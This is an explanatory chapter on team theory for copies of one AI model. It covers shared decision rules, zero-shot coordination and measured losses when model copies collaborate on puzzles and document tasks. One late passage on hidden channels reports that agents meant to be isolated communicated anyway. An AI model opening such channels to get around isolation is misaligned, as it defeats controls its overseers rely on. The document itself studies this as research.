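Several running copies of one AI model can form a team, just as the forgetful pig breeder's three decisions did. Each copy, or instance, has its own context, meaning the text it can currently see. What it does depends on that context and on the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. As Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, agents in one system often run the same model while holding separate contexts and no shared memory. The terms match as follows:

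| Instances of one model | Team |
|---|---|
| The weights | One decision rule for every member |
| An instance's context | What a member knows |
| A prompt that all instances receive and know the others receive | Common information |
| Random sampling of the output | Private randomization |
| Files or code that an instance leaves behind | An action that later members observe |

An instance that reads a program written by an earlier instance sees what that instance did, but may not see what it knew when writing it. The information structure is then nonclassical, as in Witsenhausen's problem. If the earlier instance also leaves its whole context for the later one to read, the structure becomes partially nested.

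Instances with the same weights must all follow the same rule for choosing an action from their context, a restriction that most teams don't face. They are like a forgetful Ana who can't tell Monday from Tuesday and so must use one rule for both days. They may still act differently, because their contexts differ. The rule can even assign them different roles, provided that each context contains something to tell them apart, such as "you manage the West market".

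### What identical rules cost

Under the best private rules, one shipyard manager accepts any price and the other accepts only 36, which earns 14. If two copies of a model replace the managers, and their contexts differ only in the price on offer, both copies must follow the same rule. The best deterministic rule is to accept only 36, which earns 13.5.

They can do slightly better by randomizing. Suppose each copy always accepts 36 and accepts 26 with probability $p$, independently of the other. If every ship cost 20, each copy would earn 16 half the time and $6p$ on average the other half, or $8 + 3p$ overall. Both copies accept with probability $\left(\frac{1+p}{2}\right)^2$, and the second ship then costs an extra 10. The expected profit is therefore

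$$2(8+3p) - 10\left(\frac{1+p}{2}\right)^2 = 13.5 + p - 2.5p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = 0.2$, where it equals 13.6.

Neither copy can improve on this alone. The other copy accepts with probability 0.6, so accepting an order adds $20 + 10 \times 0.6 = 26$ to the yard's expected costs. An offer of 26 exactly covers that, so a copy that always accepted 26, or always refused it, would leave the profit at 13.6. A copy that refused 36 would lower the profit.

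A random number that both copies read does not help, because both still follow the same rule whatever the number is, and so earn at most 13.6. They need something that differs between them. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes one method, in which each agent draws its own string of random bits and shares it with the others. If the strings all differ, the agents can use any fixed ordering of them to assign roles. Two copies that draw ten bits each would get the same string once in 1,024 times. This method takes a round of messages, so if the copies have no channel, someone else has to put different labels in their contexts.

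| What the two copies have | Best expected profit |
|---|---|
| One deterministic rule | 13.5 |
| One rule with private randomization | 13.6 |
| The same, plus a random number that both read | 13.6 |
| One rule that uses different role labels | 14 |

### When changing one copy cannot help

The 13.6 illustrates a theorem in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* by Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), which applies to teams in which some members are interchangeable and share a rule. A shared rule is locally optimal if the team can't do better by having all these members adopt the same slightly different rule. The theorem states that every locally optimal shared rule is also person-by-person optimal, so no member can improve the team's result by changing rules alone, even if the change is large.

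To see why, suppose one member alone could gain by switching to some action. If all the interchangeable members shift a small probability $\varepsilon$ towards that action, the chance that exactly one member's action changes is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, while the chance that two or more change is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the gain from single changes outweighs any loss from multiple changes, so the shared rule was not locally optimal.

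The deterministic shipyard rule illustrates the argument. If both copies accept only 36, the profit is 13.5. It would rise if either copy also accepted 26, but fall if both did. If each copy instead accepts 26 with probability 0.01, the profit rises to about 13.51.

Developers often train one set of weights for all the agents in a team. If training reaches a local optimum of this kind, the team's result can improve only if at least two copies change. Emmons and colleagues point out that their proof applies only to agents that can move an arbitrarily small probability onto one action, which some learned distributions, such as Gaussian ones, don't allow.

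A second theorem covers the case where copies may use different rules. Outside certain degenerate games, a locally optimal shared rule remains locally optimal when the copies can make small, possibly different changes to it at the same time if and only if the rule is deterministic. Roughly, a game is degenerate if it has an equilibrium in which the random choices do not affect the payoff, or a deterministic equilibrium in which at least two members could switch actions without lowering the payoff.

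The shipyard's profit of 13.6 depends on randomizing, so it is unstable. If one copy accepts 26 with probability $0.2 + d$ and the other with probability $0.2 - d$, the profit is $13.6 + 2.5d^2$. Widening this gap raises the profit further, until one copy accepts every order and the other accepts only 36. But two operators who adjust their own copies without consulting each other may both choose to accept every order, which lowers the profit to 12.

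Emmons and colleagues searched for the best shared rule in randomly generated games with two to five players and two to five actions. The best rule was random, and therefore unstable, in 36 to 60 percent of these games, depending on their size. It was never random in games where the highest payoffs come from everyone choosing the same action.

A stable shared rule may still fall short of the team optimum. Suppose ten robots earn 1 if all choose action A, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses B and the rest choose C, and nothing otherwise. If the robots share one rule and have no labels to tell them apart, they can achieve the second combination at most 39 percent of the time, by each choosing B with probability 0.1 and C otherwise. They do better if they all choose A, and no small change to that rule improves it.

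### Conventions that strangers don't share

Agents from separate training runs face a different problem because their rules differ. In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself and can settle on any convention that works, so agents from separate runs may settle on different ones.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two agents from separate runs match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Without a prior agreement, they should both pull the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one they can single out.

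Other-play is a training method that finds this solution. It pairs each agent with a partner for whom the labels have been shuffled, using only relabellings $\phi$ that leave the game unchanged. If $J$ is the expected reward, the method looks for rules that maximize

$$E_\phi\big[J(g_1, \phi(g_2))\big].$$

A convention that depends on arbitrary labels fails during training, so the agents learn not to rely on it.

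Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and must exchange information through a limited number of hints. One self-play agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another training run took it to mean "play your second card".

| Training method | Average score with own training partner | Average score with an agent from another run |
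|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.1 | 17.7 |
| Other-play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| Other-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.1 | 22.1 |

Other-play can fail when several incompatible rules tie for the best other-play score, because separately trained agents then have no common way to choose among them. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved that such ties can occur and that a version of other-play with a tie-breaking step is optimal. But researchers in the field had set out to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, so Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues concluded that the formal problem did not capture the field's aims.

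A later method, off-belief learning, trains an agent to interpret earlier actions as though its partner had followed a fixed reference rule, so those actions can't acquire a hidden meaning. A simpler method has since outperformed the specialized ones in Hanabi. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports that ordinary training with an unusually large bonus for randomness produces agents that score almost as well with unfamiliar partners as with the ones they trained with.

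Removing arbitrary conventions can also leave agents with nothing to coordinate on. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) give the example of two players who must pick the same card from five equally good ones. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, they let each agent see where its partner is directing its attention, which gives the two a communication channel they can use to settle on the same card.

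### Experiments with copies of language models

Copies of one language model have the same weights, so one might expect them to share conventions too. That should make it easier for them to choose the same thing and harder to choose different things. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with twelve open questions, such as "name a city" or "name a colour". The researchers asked sixteen models each question fifty times under each of three instructions, with no shared context, and also recruited 301 people. The table shows how often two independent answers agreed.

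| Who answers | Any valid answer | Told to match | Told to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model, average | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models, average | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% |
| Two copies of GPT-4o | 54% | 74% | 39% |
| Two copies of Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |

When the copies receive the same prompt, they draw their answers from the same distribution. If answer $k$ has probability $p_k$, they agree with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$, which is at least $1/K$ for $K$ possible answers. This minimum is 8 percent for months, 4 percent for letters of the alphabet, and lower for cities. The average of 27 percent therefore reflects poor randomizing as well as the limits of a shared rule. Copies differed more often when the researchers told them to write a long list and pick from it at random. Raising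 the temperature, which makes outputs more random, also helped them differ but made them worse at matching. Telling a model that the other player was an identical copy had little effect on average.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. Sinishaw and colleagues included two newer ones, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, among thirteen models that played one-shot games against copies of themselves. On their scale, 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome. In games that reward players for choosing differently from each other, three of the smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

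Two copies with identical contexts can't beat the random equilibrium in a symmetric game of this kind, so that high score means their contexts must have differed. The researchers queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, and the model probably used those positions to choose different actions. In games with four to six players, most of the open-weight models scored below equilibrium, especially with three actions to choose from. The researchers did not run the two newer models on these games because of the cost.

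A label helps only if the rule uses it. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, had two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B clear eight targets in ten steps without messages. In one version, a copy could take a target only if the other chose a different one. In another, both had to choose the same target at once. Copies that share one distribution over eight targets collide at least one time in eight. To finish the first version in four steps, they would also have to avoid collisions with six, four and two targets left, so their chance of doing so is at most

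$$\tfrac78 \times \tfrac56 \times \tfrac34 \times \tfrac12 \approx 0.27.$$

Yuan and colleagues labelled one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower". At temperature zero, the labels alone made no difference, and the copies never finished the first version. The next table gives success rates at temperature 0.7, with labels and various instructions.

| Instruction to each copy | Must divide targets | Must meet at targets | Both kinds |
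|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Predict the other copy and respond | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Reject choices that rest on arbitrary conventions | 57% | 67% | 36% |
| Work out a division of labour and take your role's part | 99% | 100% | 99% |

If each copy expects the other to take the red ball and so switches to the blue one, they collide again. The copies predicted each other correctly more than 90 percent of the time when they had to meet, but only about 30 percent of the time when they had to divide the targets. The last instruction works much better because both copies can derive the same plan from the label.

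Larger groups can fail in a similar way. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), most groups of ten Llama 3.1 8B agents failed at a number-guessing task. The agents guessed too high, all corrected at once, and then guessed too low, like power station operators who each try to correct the whole imbalance.

Even when copies only need to share a convention, they may not have a stable one. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light for free, or give up 5 to show Bob the animal. They can earn 10 with the light if they have agreed on a code, but otherwise Alice should show Bob the animal, which earns them 5.

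Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean the cat, so two copies of it could coordinate. GPT-5.2, as Bob, took the same signal to mean the dog. As Alice, GPT-5.2 paid to reveal the animal about 75 percent of the time. When told that Bob was an identical copy, it paid only about 5 percent of the time, as though the copies shared a code. But it then nearly always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not tell from the light which animal it was.

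More capable models do not reliably do better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reveal the animal more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol revealed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* that more reasoning did not help GPT-oss-120B match on multiple-choice questions. After long deliberation, it often chose the first option, even though the researchers had shuffled them.

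As a written counterpart to other-play, Hayler and colleagues proposed instructing models to avoid any choice that relies on an arbitrary convention. With this instruction, the models consistently paid to reveal the animal and earned 5. But it also stopped them from forming useful conventions in games that gave them time to do so. Yuan and colleagues included the instruction in their comparison, where it helped copies divide targets but made it harder for them to meet.

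### One objective and no channel

Team theory assumes a common objective, and shared weights don't guarantee one. Two copies told to "maximize your own reward" may follow the same rule and still have different objectives. Sinishaw and colleagues gave their models such an instruction. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, a team would cooperate and score 1. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in this game and in a similar one about contributing to a public good.

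Yuan and colleagues also had five copies harvest from a common pool, with a separate reward for each. Under the plain instruction, the pool lasted for 27 percent of the planned rounds on average. When the copies had to work out how to divide the pool, it lasted for 85 percent, although their rewards were unchanged. Separate rewards therefore only partly explain why the pool collapsed early. The copies also failed to work out what the situation required. Only observation can establish whether a set of instances shares an objective, and the answer may depend on their instructions.

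Emmons and colleagues proved that if members' payoffs differ by at most $\varepsilon$, no member can gain more than a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$ by abandoning a locally optimal shared rule. The multiple depends on the game.

The theory also assumes that the analyst knows what each member can observe. Copies without a message channel may still learn about each other from files they share, or from how someone else reacts to them. Falco (2026), in *How a group that cannot communicate knows itself by its enemy*, shows that an opponent's visible reaction to a silent team can reveal facts that no member knows alone. Isolation can also fail. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated.

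A hidden channel changes the problem the copies are solving. If the two unlabelled shipyard copies could exchange prices, they could earn 14.4 instead of 13.6. If they also exchanged random numbers to decide who accepts when both prices are 26, they could earn 15, as much as two managers with full information.

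## Copies of one AI model that exchange messages: measured losses

Two copies that can tell each other everything they know should be able to do as well as one copy that has all the information, but in experiments they usually do worse. The difference in scores is easy to measure, but it combines losses with different causes.

### What a measured gap contains

Let $V_1$ be the best expected score of one decision-maker who has all the information. Let $V_2$ be the best expected score of a team whose members each have part of it and can exchange only the messages their channel allows. Real models follow imperfect rules. If a model scores $s_1$ alone and $s_2$ as a team, then

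$$s_1 - s_2 = \underbrace{(V_1 - V_2)}_{\text{information structure}} + \underbrace{(V_2 - s_2)}_{\text{team's poor rules}} - \underbrace{(V_1 - s_1)}_{\text{single model's poor rules}}.$$

The loss from the information structure is never negative, since a central planner can't do worse than a team. But a single real model makes mistakes that narrow the gap between it and a team of real models, so the team can beat it.

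In the shipyard, one manager who knows both prices can earn 15, and two managers who can't communicate can earn 14. Suppose the two managers both accept every order and earn 12, while the single manager is careless and earns 13. The measured gap of 1 is the 1 lost to missing information, plus the 2 lost to the team's poor rules, minus the 2 lost to the single manager's carelessness. If the two managers followed their best rules, they would earn 14, which is 1 more than the careless manager.

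### Two halves of a puzzle

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured this gap on 32 kinds of small puzzle, including mazes, family trees and seating plans. They split each puzzle into two views, neither of which was enough to solve it, and gave one view to each of two copies of a model with separate contexts. The copies exchanged messages until one declared an answer or they reached 50 exchanges. For comparison, a single copy received the whole puzzle and could revise its answer once. Each answer received a score from 0 to 1.

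The collaboration tax is the single copy's average score minus the pair's, or $s_1 - s_2$. Sun and colleagues also express it as a share of the single copy's score. The table gives averages over eleven models.

| Type of puzzle | One copy, whole puzzle | One copy, both views | Two copies, one view each | Share of score lost by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding routes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 44% |
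| Relations in a network | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 24% |
| Satisfying constraints | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 15% |

Every model lost the most on routes and the least on constraints. One wrong step can make the rest of a route wrong, whereas a mistake about one family relationship doesn't affect the other answers. Weaker models generally lost more, and the weakest lost about half their score. GPT-5 scored about 0.99 alone and 0.93 as a pair of copies.

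A single copy that received both views and had to combine them itself lost less than 0.05. One member of a pair could be in nearly the same position if the other sent its whole view word for word, which was possible because the views were small and the messages had no length limit. The information structure therefore accounts for very little of the pairs' loss. Most of it comes from the copies' rules for what to say and how to use the messages they receive. Sun and colleagues calculate that 80 to 86 percent of the loss comes from coordination and the rest from the reasoning needed to combine two partial views.

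The limit of 50 exchanges accounts for little of the loss. About 4 percent of completed conversations reached it, and leaving them out lowers the average loss only from 28.1 to 27.4 percent.

### How the conversations failed

Sun and colleagues traced the failures to four points in a conversation:

| What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| A copy stated something that neither view contained | A copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped rows and columns when it listed the walls on a street map, and the pair planned its route around the wrong walls. |
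| Neither copy asked for a fact it lacked | Two copies of GPT-4o mini took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle, but never requested a particular clue. |
| The copies did not combine their views before deciding | Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on the first step through a maze and then stopped. |
| The receiving copy did not recompute the answer | A copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro drew a combined map, proposed a route through a square it had just marked as a wall, and ended the conversation. |

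About two thirds of the failed conversations had at least two of these faults, and 13 percent had none. A language model labelled the conversations. Four experts relabelled a sample of 100, and the model's labels agreed moderately to substantially with the experts' majority labels.

The researchers then added four instructions to the prompt. Each copy had to cite the source of every claim, ask its partner a specific question in its second message, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute its partner's answer before the conversation could end. These instructions recovered 38 percent of the loss, plus or minus 14 percentage points. The recovery was 27 percent for routes, 41 percent for relations and 53 percent for constraints.

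Removing the instruction to recompute cut the recovery to about 10 percent, while removing the instruction to write out the combined facts made almost no difference. The average conversation shortened from 18.2 to 15.9 turns, although the messages became longer, so the pairs did not improve by taking more turns. The new prompt changed neither the model nor what each copy could see, so the loss it recovered was due to poor rules.

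### Facts from real documents

Puzzles make it easy to control what each copy knows, but they don't require the copies to find relevant facts in long documents. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built the team problems in *TeamGym* from twelve collections of real material, including contracts, tax cases, company filings, medical records and software.

Controlling who knows what first required isolating the facts that each decision needs. A set of facts is called sufficient if a single decision is best in every case consistent with those facts. The facts in a sufficient set are pivotal if removing any one of them would make the set insufficient. For example, a tax deduction might depend on a person's income, their marital status and one rule in the tax code. Knowing only two of these would leave the amount uncertain.

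Nobody can list every case consistent with a set of facts, so Park and colleagues approximated this definition. They collected candidate facts from expert annotations and worked solutions, then used language models to check that the set supported the correct decision and that each fact was necessary. They kept a case only if GPT-5.5 could solve it at least once when given all the facts, which may slightly exaggerate how well GPT-5.5 does alone. In a later audit of 40 cases, GPT-5.4 confirmed that 129 of 134 facts were necessary.

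The experiment had three conditions. In the two team conditions, a coordinator questioned one member at a time, received 15 replies in all, and then made the decision. All the roles used the same model.

| Condition | Average success |
|---|---|
| One copy receives all the pivotal facts | 63.4% |
| Each team member receives one of the facts | 40.5% |
| Each member receives documents that contain its fact | 20.6% |

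Dividing the facts therefore lowered success by 22.9 percentage points, which Park and colleagues call the communication gap. Having to find the facts in documents lowered it by another 19.9 points, which they call the retrieval gap. The retrieval gap does not come from working in a team, because a single copy also does worse when it has to search documents.

Part of the communication gap comes from formatting errors. In the legal cases, the software could not read 276 of the 2,608 team attempts, and 250 of these came from the two Claude models. Excluding all unreadable attempts reduces the legal communication gap from 25.5 to 20.5 points.

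The models also differ widely, which the averages don't show. The next table compares GPT-5.5 with the average of all eight models when they receive the pivotal facts directly.

| Decision | GPT-5.5 alone | GPT-5.5 team | Average alone | Average team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing company filings | 87% | 87% | 59% | 25% |
| Calculating tax | 93% | 91% | 64% | 37% |
| Reviewing medical records | 97% | 66% | 79% | 45% |
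| Answering questions about code | 84% | 44% | 49% | 35% |
| Repairing code | 72% | 19% | 9% | 2% |

On company filings, success did not fall with the GPT-5.5 team, but it fell from 70 percent to zero with the Qwen3-32B team. Both teams started with the same facts, divided among their members in the same way. The best possible rules for that division must do at least as well as GPT-5.5 did, so missing information can't explain why the Qwen3-32B team failed. The failure came from how its members reported the facts or how its coordinator used them.

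The averages describe older and often small models, because seven of the eight models in TeamGym and most of those in the collaboration tax study date from 2025. The eighth TeamGym model, GPT-5.5, dates from 2026. Its results suggest that better models lose less on questions about text, but its losses on code were still large.

### Information that the team had but did not use

Several of Park and colleagues' experiments hold the available information fixed and change something that would make no difference to an ideal decision-maker.

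In one experiment, they kept only the facts that members had reported correctly and asked the decision-maker to decide again. They then added correct inferences that members had drawn during the conversation, but no direct statement of the answer. An ideal decision-maker would have drawn these inferences itself. Adding them raised success by 15 to 18 points when Qwen3 models made the decision and by 6 to 8 points when GPT-5.5 did.

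Irrelevant messages did more harm. In 44 tax cases, a few members held all the pivotal facts. Giving documents to the other members cut success from 70 percent to 23 percent. When the researchers then deleted those members' messages, left everything else unchanged and asked for a new decision, success rose from 21 percent to 69 percent. An ideal decision-maker never gains from losing messages, since it could ignore them.

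A coordinator can also ask too narrow a question. In the finance cases, Park and colleagues compared a coordinator's questions with a system in which every member spoke in turn about the whole problem. When each member held one fact, the coordinator's team succeeded in 63 percent of cases, and the team that spoke in turn succeeded in 81 percent. When one member held all the facts but one, the figures were 36 and 68 percent. The coordinator nearly always chose the right member but asked about only part of what that member knew, and the member answered only what it was asked. Much of the extra loss disappeared when the question also included a list of the topics of the member's facts and an instruction to report on each.

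Limits on message length, by contrast, change the information structure. GPT-5.5 teams working from legal documents succeeded in 55 percent of cases when messages were limited to 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and in 79 percent when the limit was 128. Raising the limit to 256 brought no further gain. Some of the loss at 32 tokens may be avoidable, since a team with a better code could have fit more information into a short message.

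### Planners, specialists and reviewers

Many AI systems assign different roles to their modules, whether or not the modules run the same model. For example, a planner might read a customer's request and write instructions for an executor. Each role has its own prompt and so its own decision rule, whereas identical copies must share one. But the executor usually receives the plan without everything the planner read, so if it meets an obstacle, it may not know which parts of the plan it can safely change.

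Code repair in TeamGym comes close to this arrangement. Specialists hold evidence about different parts of a program, and one copy writes the repair after reading their messages. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 72 percent of attempts when the writer had all the evidence, but in only 19 percent when it relied on the specialists' messages. Each specialist's evidence averaged about 3,600 tokens of code and program output, compared with about 100 tokens for a legal fact. The specialists' summaries probably left out details that the writer needed, so some of this loss may come from the information structure. The test had only twelve tasks, and the other models completed none of them under any condition.

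Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, separate the two kinds of loss for a planner that relies on specialists' reports. If $H$ is everything the planner has received, its probability of error is

$$r(H) + e(H),$$

where $r(H)$ is the lowest probability of error that the information allows and $e(H)$ is what the planner adds by using it badly. A reviewer who reads the same reports can reduce only $e(H)$. To reduce $r(H)$, someone has to return to the original records.

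The test used eight scheduling problems. A service centre had more appointments than it could handle, and outside providers could take some of them. Each specialist read one record and reported whether a particular provider was available. A language-model planner then proposed a schedule or reported that none was possible.

| Procedure | Correct decisions | Extra records read, on average |
|---|---|---|
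| Planner alone | 5 of 8 | 0 |
| Reviewer with the same reports | 5 of 8 | 0 |
| Reviewer who can open the records | 8 of 8 | 2.25 |

Ao and colleagues calculated the best possible decision for each set of reports. The planner and the first reviewer had chosen it in every case, so $e(H)$ was zero and all three errors came from missing information. Eight cases are too few to estimate how often review helps, but it could not help in these because the decisions were already the best possible given the reports.

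### What specialists should report

A better report can sometimes replace a second look at the records. Suppose a service centre has twelve appointments and room for eleven. Each appointment has a 40 percent chance of having no outside provider available. Otherwise, its record names one of six equally likely providers. Each specialist reads one record and may answer one yes-or-no question, either whether a particular provider is available or whether any provider is. The answer to the first question may settle the schedule immediately, and a yes to the second tells the coordinator that the record is worth opening.

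By Ao and colleagues' formula, the coordinator has to open an average of 0.51 records if all twelve specialists answer the question about a particular provider, and 1.00 if they all answer the question about any provider. The average is lowest, at 0.39, when two specialists answer the question about any provider and the other ten answer the question about a particular one.

Ao and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of allocation problems with independent records, every specialist's best report takes one of two forms. The first names the most likely resources and groups absence with all the remaining ones. The second reports absence separately, names as many of the most likely resources as possible, and groups the rest as "available". A designer therefore doesn't have to search every possible way of summarizing a record.

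In a test with language models on 24 scheduling cases, every specialist reported correctly and every final decision was correct. Coordinators opened an average of 1.46 extra records when all specialists were asked about a particular provider, 1.58 when all were asked about any provider, and 1.00 with the best mixture of the two questions. The agents used their information well under all three designs, so the differences came from what the reports contained.

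A report that often settles the matter immediately can require much more work when it doesn't. Suppose there are 100 appointments, one too many. Each has a 10 percent chance of having an available provider, who is equally likely to be any of 100 people. Asking about particular providers settles the schedule immediately about 10 percent of the time, but the coordinator opens 9.1 records on average. Asking whether any provider is available almost never settles it immediately, but the coordinator never opens more than one record. A developer who judged the reports by how often they settled the schedule immediately would therefore choose the ones that leave the coordinator more records to open.

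### Mixing models

Using a stronger model in one role can change how the others should communicate. When the same Qwen3 model filled every role in TeamGym, teams did better if members spoke in turn than if they all answered at the same time. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision from the Qwen3 models' messages, teams did best if members answered at the same time. Members who speak in turn can build on each other's facts, which helps a weak decision-maker most, but they can also repeat each other's mistakes.

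Sun and colleagues paired strong models with a weak one, GPT-4.1 nano. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35, and one of each scored 0.73. When GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro was paired with GPT-4.1 nano, the mixed pair also scored closer to two copies of the strong model than to two copies of the weak one. The stronger model can make up for some of its partner's failures, but in all three combinations the mixed pair scored lower than two copies of the strong model.

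### When splitting the work helps

A single copy with every document has at least as much information as a team that divides the same documents, yet the team sometimes does better. Park and colleagues ran this comparison for some of their models and collections:

| Model and documents | One copy with all the documents | Team that divides them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, annual reports | 73% | 90% |
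| Gemma 3 27B, contracts | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5, contracts | 87% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5, banking regulations | 89% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, contracts | 93% | 60% |

On the annual reports, GPT-5.5 working alone solved every case when it was given just the pivotal facts, but only 73 percent when it had to find them in the documents. The team of copies fell only from 93 to 90 percent. Dividing the reports lost the team a little accuracy through communication but prevented a much larger loss from searching. There were only 30 cases, so the team's lead with full documents was five cases. GPT-5.5 working alone gave no usable answer in 18 of the 60 finance cases, which may account for some of its eight failures on the annual reports.

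Tests on biomedical papers give clearer evidence that a single model uses a long text imperfectly. GPT-5.5 answered 93 percent of the questions correctly when it received only the relevant sentences, but 31 percent when it received all the material that the team would have divided. Unusable answers account for at most 7 of the 31 failures with the full material. The additional text would not have misled an ideal reader, so the single copy performed far below what its information allowed.

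Dividing the work made the search harder for GPT-5.5 on the banking regulations. When it received documents instead of facts, its score fell 11 points working alone and 28 points working as a team. A member who reads only part of the material may be unable to tell which passages matter, because that can depend on facts only a colleague has. If so, part of the loss comes from the information structure, and better reading alone would not remove that part.

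Across eleven of the twelve collections, 17.5 percent of the planned single-copy runs exceeded the model's context window, the most text it can process at once. Park and colleagues left these runs out of the single copies' success rates. For Qwen3-32B, 61 percent of the legal cases were too long for the context window, so only a team of copies could process the full text.

Two models in the collaboration tax study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also did better in pairs than alone on the constraint puzzles. Those puzzles are short, so a long context can't be the reason. Sun and colleagues point out that a model may follow a different rule in conversation than it does alone. If a single copy doesn't use the best rule, a pair could do better.

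### Training a team on its results

Better prompts recover only part of the loss from poor rules, but training can change the rules. Park and colleagues trained teams of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, with a reward that depended only on the quality of the team's decision. In one experiment, a coordinator questioned the members, and in the other, each speaker either chose the next speaker or ended the conversation with a decision.

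| Training | Test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator and members, on contracts | Other contracts | 12.0% | 22.4% |
| | Merger agreements | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| Members choose the next speaker, on financial documents | Other company filings | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| | Annual reports, with larger teams than in training | 33.5% | 41.1% |

The teams learned to involve more of their members, although the reward did not require it. On contracts, the coordinator questioned everyone in 100 percent of cases, up from 81 percent. The change carried over to merger agreements, where the coordinator went from questioning everyone in 20 of 26 cases to doing so in all 26, but the decisions hardly improved.

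The larger teams' scores are also not straightforward to interpret. After training, more of their conversations reached a decision. But when GPT-5.5 made the final decision from conversations held before and after training, it did not do clearly better with the later ones, which did not clearly contain more of the pivotal facts. On company filings, the trained teams did bring out more of the facts. Park and colleagues trained each kind of team only once, so another run might turn out differently.

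Chen and colleagues treat a team of language models as a Dec-POMDP, like the two agents in the tiger problem. An agent's observation is the text it receives, and its action is a whole response. Its rule can use only as much of its history as fits in its context window, so it may forget earlier text in a long task. The tiger agents choose among three actions, but a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{50}$ possible ten-token responses, so nobody can search through the possible rules as researchers do for the tiger problem.

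The method gives each agent a small additional network that keeps a running summary of what the agent has seen and heard. During training, the network predicts the task's state and the partner's actions, and the environment supplies the correct answers. After training, each agent uses only its own summary and history. On Minecraft, web search and tool-use tasks, teams trained this way did better than teams trained by an ordinary method with a central critic. The gain was largest on tasks with many turns, and both kinds of prediction contributed to it.

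Chen and colleagues prove that if the agents' summaries retain everything relevant to the team's reward, they lose nothing useful for predicting it. In the tiger problem, an agent's belief about the tiger's location does not meet this condition, because the reward also depends on the other agent's next action. Training the summary to predict both the state and the other agent's actions addresses this problem but does not guarantee that the summary retains enough.
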